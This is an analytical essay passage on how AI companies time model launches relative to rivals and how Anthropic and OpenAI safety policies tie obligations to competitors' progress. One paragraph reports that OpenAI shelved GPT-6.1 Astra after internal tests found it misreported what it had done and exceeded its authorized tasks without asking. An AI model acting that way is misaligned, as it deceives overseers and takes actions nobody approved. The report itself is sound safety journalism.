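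Many people outside a company also use its models before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* records that more than 100 outside testers worked with versions of the model, starting in early March 2024, two months before the public saw it. Business customers get early access too, and some buy from several AI companies. Researchers who change employers know roughly what their old colleagues were working on. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta's new laboratory or for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief.

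A rival can learn from a name in an app's code that a model exists, but little about when it will launch and nothing about how strong it is. Leaks on 1 and 2 November 2026 reportedly gave names for the next models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI name, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right. The leaked version number for Anthropic's models was 5.5, but the company launched them a week later as 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A rival that took 5.5 as a sign of a larger advance might have aimed too high.

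A company trying to match a rival's launch most needs to know how strong the new model will be, but the evidence is usually the rival's claims about its own tests. An anonymous model on the Arena is a partial exception, because anyone can try it. However, a model can lead the Arena and still be far behind on Epoch's index, as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o was.

### Launches within hours or days of each other

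On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5, and within hours OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions. The timing is the only evidence that OpenAI chose the day because of Google, though observers tend to assume that when two companies launch almost together, one is trying to spoil the other's launch. Neither was a general release, and the public could not use Sora until December. A matching rule based on a general index would not have covered a video generator.

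There is better evidence for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O, began (Fortune, 2024). Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI might have managed to "steal some thunder" from the conference. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date in advance, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. According to three sources, members of the safety team felt pressure to fit new tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began.

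So OpenAI had a deadline, and the date of Google's conference was public, but nothing in these reports connects the two. If OpenAI did set its deadline because of Google's plans, it cut its safety testing short to be first, which is troubling. The haste is no less troubling if the deadline came from OpenAI's own plans, but a matching rule would not have prevented it in that case.

OpenAI could not have excused the launch by saying that Google was about to release a better model. On Epoch's corrected data, the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from that May scored 127.2, below GPT-4o's 128.8 and slightly below the GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI had been selling since April.

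The public knew far more in advance about GPT-5.2. About a week after Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes" from Google's resurgence, Fortune reported. In his "code red" memo at the start of December, he told them that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reproduces a report from The Verge, whose sources said that OpenAI had moved the planned launch from later in December to 9 December because of its competitors. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cautioned that the date could change, and OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

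On the day it launched GPT-5.2, OpenAI denied that Google had determined the timing. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, as saying that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Customers including the legal start-up Harvey and the software company Box had tested it for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

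Both sides agree that the model was ready, and they differ only on whether OpenAI brought the date forward. If OpenAI had planned to launch by the end of December, it moved the launch up by at most 20 days. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that a rival had rushed her company, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what The Verge's sources said. But anyone who read the press in the first week of December knew the model's name, its launch date to within two days, and OpenAI's claim that it would pass Gemini 3. The model did pass Gemini 3 on Epoch's index, though the standard version did so only narrowly.

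The closest pair of launches came on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* quotes a press report that OpenAI timed its announcement for "the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. The quoted passage gives no evidence for this, and the report places the launch on a Wednesday, although 5 February was a Thursday.

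The two companies at least had a motive to upstage each other. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) describes a dispute over advertising, in which Anthropic promoted Claude as ad-free soon after OpenAI introduced adverts for ChatGPT's free users. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had the top score on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* claimed a new industry high on the same test. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) notes that Anthropic was comparing its model with GPT-5.2 as OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic may not have known about the new model, or it may have known but had no scores for it to publish.

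Neither company can have built its model in response to the other's. OpenAI had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment, so a working version existed well before that morning.

Which model launched first, even by minutes, could still change the verdict on OpenAI. With a two-point margin and no lag window, GPT-5.3-Codex was a match if Opus 4.6 was already out, because it scored only 1.2 points higher than Opus 4.6. If OpenAI launched first, the best rival model was still Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.3-Codex led it by 3.2 points. Opus 4.6 matched its rivals in either order.

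A company that sees a rival's launch can change its own price and publicity within days, but not its model's ability. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra. Its launch page compared the new model with Fable 5.2, so OpenAI had collected results for its rival's model in just over a week. The idea that OpenAI also copied the price is a guess based on the timing, but it is more plausible than most guesses about launch dates because a price change needs no development time.

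### Why announced dates can mislead

In 1986 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed markets in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. They showed that announcing a new product before it is available can persuade buyers to wait for it instead of adopting the old one. Such an announcement can decide which product wins, and it can leave buyers as a whole worse off even when it is true.

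In 2001 Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied "vaporware", software that companies announce but deliver late or never. Companies can miss dates through honest mistakes, but the three researchers argued that some announce dates they do not expect to meet, to discourage competitors from entering the market.

AI companies have similar reasons to announce early. A business that builds its software around one model finds it costly to switch, so the promise of a better model next month may stop it from signing with a competitor today. A matching company that relied on such promises would let its rivals influence its target. If a rival exaggerated how good its next model was or announced too early a release date, the company could release something well above anything on sale. If the rival kept quiet, the company would aim too low and lose customers.

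Launch dates that companies announce in good faith also slip. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time, without setting a new date. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, Altman said the company wanted more safety checks because it could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released it the following month. A year later the US administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and Altman told Axios that the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials. No competitor could have predicted that delay from OpenAI's progress alone.

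The most important case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived people more often than its predecessor, sometimes by misreporting what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

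According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the model had fixed an earlier problem with laziness, and OpenAI planned to keep the underlying system and train it further. OpenAI went ahead with a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced the cancellation, but nothing suggests that either company arranged the timing. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, confirms that customers got no upgrade from GPT-6 Astra until 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

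Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the new launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI may simply have launched when it was ready, rather than to coincide with the debut, because it had been working on stronger safeguards since September and had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause.

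### Three tests for four launches

The simplest way to deal with this uncertainty is to ignore what the company knew and look only at the order of release. A launch then counts as following if a rival had already released a model at least as good, and as leading otherwise.

The counterfactual test measures how far a launch raised the public frontier, and for how long, compared with what would have happened without it. Multiplying the rise in points by its duration in days gives a figure in point-days. Gemini 3 Pro raised Epoch's record by 2.8 points for 23 days, until GPT-5.2 Pro passed it, which makes about 64 point-days.

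That figure assumes that OpenAI would have launched on 11 December anyway. If The Verge's sources were right and OpenAI would otherwise have waited until the end of the month, the record would have stayed at GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 for another 20 days instead of rising to 155.1. Gemini 3 would then have added up to 96 more point-days by prompting OpenAI to launch earlier. This indirect effect could have been larger than the direct one, but it depends entirely on the disputed date.

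The third test is the company's intention. A launch counts as following if the company meant only to match what rivals had released or were about to release.

The table applies the three tests to four imaginary launches.

| Launch | Order of publication | Counterfactual test | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day before a better rival model | Leads | Moves the frontier forward by a day | Depends on what the company expected |
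| One hour after an equal rival model, with a model finished months earlier | Follows | Adds nothing | Follows if the company was waiting for the rival |
| Two companies launch because each expects the other to | The first leads and the second follows | Each adds little alone, but together they move the frontier | Both follow |
| Shortly before a rival model that the rival then withdraws | Leads | Adds more than the company expected | Follows |

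If the first company's model is three points above anything on sale and the rival passes it a day later, it adds three point-days, about a twentieth of Gemini 3 Pro's direct effect. Judging by order of publication treats this like a six-month lead, which seems too harsh. But the counterfactual test is just as lenient towards a company that knew nothing of the rival's plans, hoped to lead for months and was unlucky. To avoid rewarding bad luck, the test would have to use the lead the company could reasonably have expected, which again depends on what it knew.

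Intention doesn't settle the first case either. A company that knows a rival will release a better model tomorrow may launch today because it believes it is only matching, or because it wants one day of headlines. Whichever its reason, it knows and does the same thing.

The second launch shows a fault in the lag window. A company that finishes a model in spring and holds it until a rival releases an equal one in autumn has followed the matching rule exactly. But even a one-day window excludes the rival's new model from the comparison, so the launch counts as a lead unless some older model was nearly as good. A company that never meant to wait and happened to launch an hour after its rival would be judged the same way. The two companies differ only in intention, and there could be good evidence that the first one meant to wait, such as dated test results and a recorded decision to hold the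 model back.

The third launch is the hardest to judge with the counterfactual test. Once both companies have decided to launch, removing either launch changes almost nothing, because the other still happens. Each company can truthfully say that its launch made little difference, even though the frontier would have stayed where it was if neither had launched.

This can happen between two companies that would both prefer to wait. Suppose each thinks that leading needlessly is twice as bad as letting the other go first. If p is the chance that the other will launch, the expected harm is 2(1 − p) from launching and p from waiting, so each company launches if it puts p above two-thirds. If both put it at 60 per cent, both wait, even though each thinks the other will probably launch. If a rumour then raises both estimates to 70 per cent, both launch and move the frontier, and each turns out to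 have been right that the other would launch.

The counterfactual test can handle this case if it is applied to the company's policy rather than the single launch. If the company had been known never to launch in response to a forecast, its rival would have had less reason to expect a launch, and might have waited too. But an outsider can't calculate the effect of such a policy in point-days.

The fourth launch resembles what could have happened in September 2026. A company that thought OpenAI would launch GPT-6.1 Astra on 16 October could have released a model as good as it expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be on 25 September, expecting to move the frontier forward by three weeks. OpenAI then withdrew its model and released nothing stronger than GPT-6 Astra until 17 November. If no other rival reached that level first, the company would have led for 53 days. It would also have put pressure on OpenAI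 just when OpenAI had decided to slow down for safety.

A careful company would include the chance of withdrawal in its forecast. If a rival has an 80% chance of launching in three weeks and a 20% chance of launching in ten, the expected lead is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 weeks, nearly 50% longer than the planned three weeks.

Order of publication is the best of the three tests for a rule that outsiders have to apply, because anyone can check it. It is sometimes unfair to a company that led by a day, but the company can avoid this by waiting. The counterfactual test is better for judging how much harm a lead did, because it comes closest to what people worried about a race care about. The intention test is useful mainly where a company has records of having held a model back.

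### "They were about to release it anyway"

A company that has gone first can still argue that its launch should not count against it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A rival has a model at least as capable as the one the company is launching.
2. The rival will release it soon.
3. The rival will do so whether or not the company launches first.
4. Moving the public frontier forward by such a short time does little harm.

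If all four are true, the launch is nearly harmless, and a rule against it loses the company customers for almost no benefit. LawrenceC's defence of Claude 3 used the first two. Company policies that refer to rivals being on track to reach a certain capability level rely on similar reasoning.

The first premise is often plausible, since the leading companies have usually been within a few months of one another. The second is riskier. In December 2025 the press predicted GPT-5.2's release date to within two days, but OpenAI had finished that model and customers were testing it. OpenAI had also set a planned release month for GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model never came out.

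The third premise can fail in two ways. The rival may launch sooner because of the company's launch, as The Verge's sources said OpenAI did after Gemini 3. Or the rival may have been holding its model back and would have kept doing so if the company had not launched. If OpenAI's managers had known in November 2022 that Anthropic had a working Claude, they could have justified releasing ChatGPT on the grounds that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot anyway. By Dario Amodei's account, Anthropic was not about to release one, and went ahead only after someone else had. But Claude came out the following March, so OpenAI's forecast would have looked correct afterwards.

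A company's forecast that a rival will launch soon can be self-fulfilling, because the company's own launch may prompt the rival's. The rival then seems to have been planning to launch all along. The company can reply that it should forecast what the rival would do if the company held back, using only evidence from before the rival could have heard of its plans. That is the right forecast to make, but once the company launches, nobody can observe what the rival would have done otherwise.

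Critics can also object that the argument can't be verified. The evidence may be a conversation with a shared customer or a remark by a new employee, which the company can't publish. Rivals could settle the matter by telling each other their launch dates, but competition law makes that risky.

The company could write down its forecast before the launch, with a date, a level of capability and a probability, and give it to an outside auditor. The auditor could later check whether events the company gave a 90 per cent chance happened nine times in ten. This would expose a company that was usually wrong, but slowly. Ten forecasts would take a company that launches often about a year, and a forecaster who is right only 70 per cent of the time would still have a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine of them right. The record would also credit the company with correctly forecasting launches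 that it had itself provoked.

The argument is also self-serving, because the company making it wants to launch and suffers little if it is wrong. Its defenders can reply that a motive to believe something does not make it false, and that the company could correct for the bias by leaving the forecast to people with no stake in the launch. This would help only if those people could also stop the launch.

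The fourth premise looks reasonable for a single launch, but the time can add up over many. Epoch's index has had 17 new leaders since GPT-4. If each had come two weeks early and brought every later one forward by two weeks, the field would now be 34 weeks ahead. That is an upper limit, since a company that hurries one launch doesn't necessarily finish the next one sooner.

Even where all four premises hold, the argument gives the company little reason to go first. If the rival will launch within days, the company can wait and lose only those days. If it would lose months of sales by waiting, the rival's launch is not as close as the argument requires. The company could answer that a few days matter a great deal commercially, because the first launch gets the attention and the second looks like a copy. That may well be true, but it is a reason for wanting to lead, and the matching rule requires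 a company to give up that advantage.

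## Company policies that depend on what rivals do

No written promise to stay level with rivals is known, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies under which their duties change with other developers' progress. The drafters faced the same problems as anyone writing a matching rule: how to measure a rival's model, how much time should count, and how much the company has to know.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the danger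 would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

So version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a rival, even one that had not yet passed the threshold. The footnote did not define "about to" in weeks or set a standard of evidence. It used a form of the argument that a rival will pass the threshold anyway, and did not address whether Anthropic's own decision might speed up the rival.

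### What Anthropic promises when it is ahead

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes the old commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits the main commitment but not the footnote. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct changes Anthropic's duties.

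Two of the three depend on the term "highly capable", which describes a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, when automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine in a year, they would have to multiply it by 81.

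The first clause applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic does not define a significant lead. The clause seems to mean the time before a competitor also has a highly capable model, but "soon" is not defined, so the required lead might be three months or a year. Anthropic also needs clear evidence before the duty to delay begins, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has that lead. It therefore never has to delay if it is unsure how far its rivals have got.

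The second clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does. This matching rule for safety does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case.

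The third clause covers individual safety measures. If a competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it does not have to delay anything.

The first two clauses leave a large gap. If a rival is close behind and Anthropic doubts that rival's safeguards, neither clause requires a delay, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Yet this is when the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it made its freedom to pause explicit in version 3.1, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer. Pausing in these cases is still optional, however, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell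 which situation it is in.

The rules for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, still follow the old footnote's reasoning. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others create anyway, it must report what it knows about competitors' current and future capabilities and safeguards. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve. This improves on the footnote because somebody has to write the comparison down and somebody else has to accept it. Anthropic may still redact parts of the public version.

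### The threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

The appendix was soon tested when Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, quotes the filing. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before the disclosure, it had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

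The two statements are compatible, because a company's rate of progress can double before any one model stands out. But Appendix A applies to a company that has a highly capable model or will imminently have one. The filing did not identify the future models or give dates for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first half of the lead clause is met.

The second half looks harder to meet. Later that month, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about the same on Epoch's index, and OpenAI reported measurements of a stronger, unreleased model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites OpenAI's claim of strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This makes it difficult to claim clear evidence that no competitor will automate its research soon, though it doesn't show how close OpenAI is to doing so.

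Anthropic slowed down anyway, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and recently pausing the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November in The Straits Times. Dario Amodei said the pretraining delay was proactive and did not follow a safety incident. The company seems to have acted more at its own discretion than because of Appendix A. Discretion can produce a longer delay than a rule would, but rivals cannot plan around it and critics cannot hold the company to it.

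### Why Anthropic changed the policy, and what critics made of it

Anthropic (2026) explained when announcing the rewrite that its fixed thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company. As an example, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

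In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky maintains that specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

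Zvi replied that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future coordination harder, between companies and with governments, though he gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. He summed up the new position as no longer holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The July text is looser than either summary because it doesn't require a competitor to have released or even finished a model. The lead clause applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon.

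In a second post, Zvi called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic revised it four times between February and July, and two of the revisions changed the threshold that triggers the competitor clauses. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By version 3.4, the threshold depended on the actual pace of progress, so AI tools that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and the revisions look like honest attempts to do so, but the threshold doesn't firmly bind a company that can redefine it.

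Zvi also relays an objection that if Anthropic can't trust its own measurements of the capabilities that might trigger a pause, this counts against voluntary self-regulation in general. The objection is stronger against Appendix A than against the policy it replaced. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold, and it must now make the same judgment about competitors' models as well, which it can't inspect.

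### OpenAI's two clauses

In the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

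This resembles Anthropic's old footnote but requires something to have already happened, so a rumour about a rival's plans is not enough. Comparing safeguards is harder, because companies keep many of the details secret to stop people from getting round them.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 makes a stronger promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

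| Policy | What the clause requires of rivals | Time | Standard of knowledge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | One has passed a danger threshold or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Imminent, with no figure | None stated | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, first clause | None will soon have a highly capable model | "Soon", with no figure | Clear evidence | Anthropic must delay until risk is contained or its lead is gone |
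| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | After the event | Rigorous confirmation | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective |
| OpenAI Charter | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI first | Two years, as an example | Better-than-even chance | OpenAI must stop competing and help |

Of the four clauses, only the Charter's gives numbers for both time and probability, but it would still be hard to enforce. OpenAI could dispute that a rival shares its values, or reply that it is equally close to AGI. The Charter also gives OpenAI an incentive to believe that its rivals are far from success, because it can then carry on as before. The other three clauses create the opposite incentive, since they give a company more freedom if it believes that rivals are close or have already gone further.

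None of these clauses limits how capable a model may be. Anthropic could release a model ten points above any rival's on Epoch's index and still comply with Appendix A if it could make a strong case that the model was safe. That release would break the matching rule. A company that matched its rivals' best model but had much worse safeguards would satisfy the matching rule and might breach Anthropic's second clause. The clauses deal with the harm a company's own models could do, while the matching rule is meant to limit how rivals react.

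Both still depend on who is ahead. Appendix A needs even more information than the matching rule, because it also counts unreleased models.

### Proposals for a common pace

In the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), restates the essay's three steps. First, AI companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to employees'. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive,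 Jensen Huang, disagreed.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the sequel's five proposals for legislation:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model
- evaluators inside the companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors
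- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

The article also mentions critics who think this falls short, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Neither list defines a lead, and the five proposals don't need a definition because each would apply to a company whether or not it was ahead. This avoids most of the problems with a matching rule, but the proposals require a government or a general agreement, while a single company can adopt a matching rule on its own. Government involvement may also matter legally, since competitors who agreed among themselves when to launch could breach competition law.

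Amodei wants Anthropic to set off a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices help it recruit staff and win customers, and other companies copy them. He writes that this works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that it still works to some extent from behind. Zvi responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can raise standards from second place, racing for first as well is not a great tradeoff.

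The disagreement is about how much influence a company loses by coming second, and there is little evidence on either side. In Amodei's main example, job candidates tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in those practices. This could happen even if Anthropic did not have the best model. A company that only matched its rivals might recruit almost as well, or it might lose the most ambitious researchers to whoever was ahead.

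### Possible repairs to the matching rule

A company that still wanted to promise not to exceed its rivals could make the promise more precise by stating a margin. A two-point margin would have settled part of the Claude 3 dispute immediately, because a lead of 0.3 points on Epoch's index would have counted as a match. A margin could also define "significant lead". In mid-2026 the error in a leading model's score was at least three points in either direction. If errors are independent, a clear lead between two such models would have to be more than four points, which is over three and a half months of progress at the usual pace. A company that promised to act on smaller leads would often be responding to measurement error.

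The margin means little unless the policy names an index and fixes its version, because indices disagree and their makers change the tests. A company could not easily cheat by splitting a large advance into small launches, because its models are compared only with rivals' models. After two two-point steps, its model would be four points above a rival that started level and had not changed. But the company could launch a model with a low limit on effort and raise the limit after the test, or improve the model later under the same name, so the margin has to apply to updates as well as launches.

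Anthropic has already adopted a fixed waiting period. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. The wait is timed from Anthropic's own model, so the company doesn't need to know anything about its rivals, which makes the rule much easier to follow than a lag window.

If the numbers in Amodei's proposal were used as lag windows, the same launch could count as leading or following depending on the number chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 was about level with a rival model 79 days old, so with a two-point margin it would count as following under a 60-day window and leading under a 90-day one. A 14-day window would lower the ceiling by only half a point, a difference no current index can reliably detect. Any lag window also needs a fixed starting date. Otherwise, under a rule like Anthropic's,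 a company could keep using an earlier version of almost the same model and claim that the new one was still waiting.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding models back before release does not slow the growth of capabilities, but it answers one objection to waiting, that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models for six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might barely change. That depends on how much they learn from released models and how much from leaks, published research and former employees.

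An outside evaluator could see the unreleased models, and Anthropic has tried this with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which is well inside that interval.

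In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the public report gave only "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private one. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. After the investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company now appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

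So METR removed much of the doubt about whether Anthropic was presenting its position fairly, but could not say for certain which side of the line Anthropic was on. Its review also came out 113 days after the date it assessed, more than twice as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index. METR examined only one company, and judging a lead requires comparing at least two. A scorekeeper would need similar access to OpenAI and Google, and might have to publish only a verdict. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, and it withheld forecasts for future models, among other things, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, but a judge of a "significant lead" would need those forecasts most. A company could exploit the arrangement by redacting too much, or by choosing a reviewer that depends on its goodwill. Anthropic's policy tries to prevent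 such a choice by barring reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requiring the trust's approval.

A company could give an outsider a dated, private record of its launch plans, to be opened later. This would help most with disputes about motive. If OpenAI had done this before Gemini 3 came out, the record would show whether it later moved GPT-5.2's date forward. Rivals would not see each other's plans, which should reduce the risk under competition law.

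The record would not make forecasts more reliable, since even sincere plans can fail, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could also file several plans and open only the one that suited it, or always write down the earliest possible date so that no launch looked hurried. The outsider would have to keep and open every version.

Dated versions of Anthropic's prospectus are useful because anyone can compare them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold. Investors can sue over false statements in a US prospectus, so these statements carry more weight than Anthropic's informal remarks about the frontier.

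Comparing only dangerous abilities would have ended the Claude 3 dispute differently, because hardly anyone claimed that the model was dangerous. Appendix A already does this in its first two clauses, which depend on one ability, automated AI research. The trouble METR had with that ability shows that a narrower comparison isn't necessarily easier to make. A narrower comparison also gives a company a reason to define the ability so that its next model falls just short.

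Automated research raises a further problem for any rule about launches, because a model can speed up AI development inside the company even if customers never use it. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A matching rule would not have applied to any of them until Anthropic decided to sell it.
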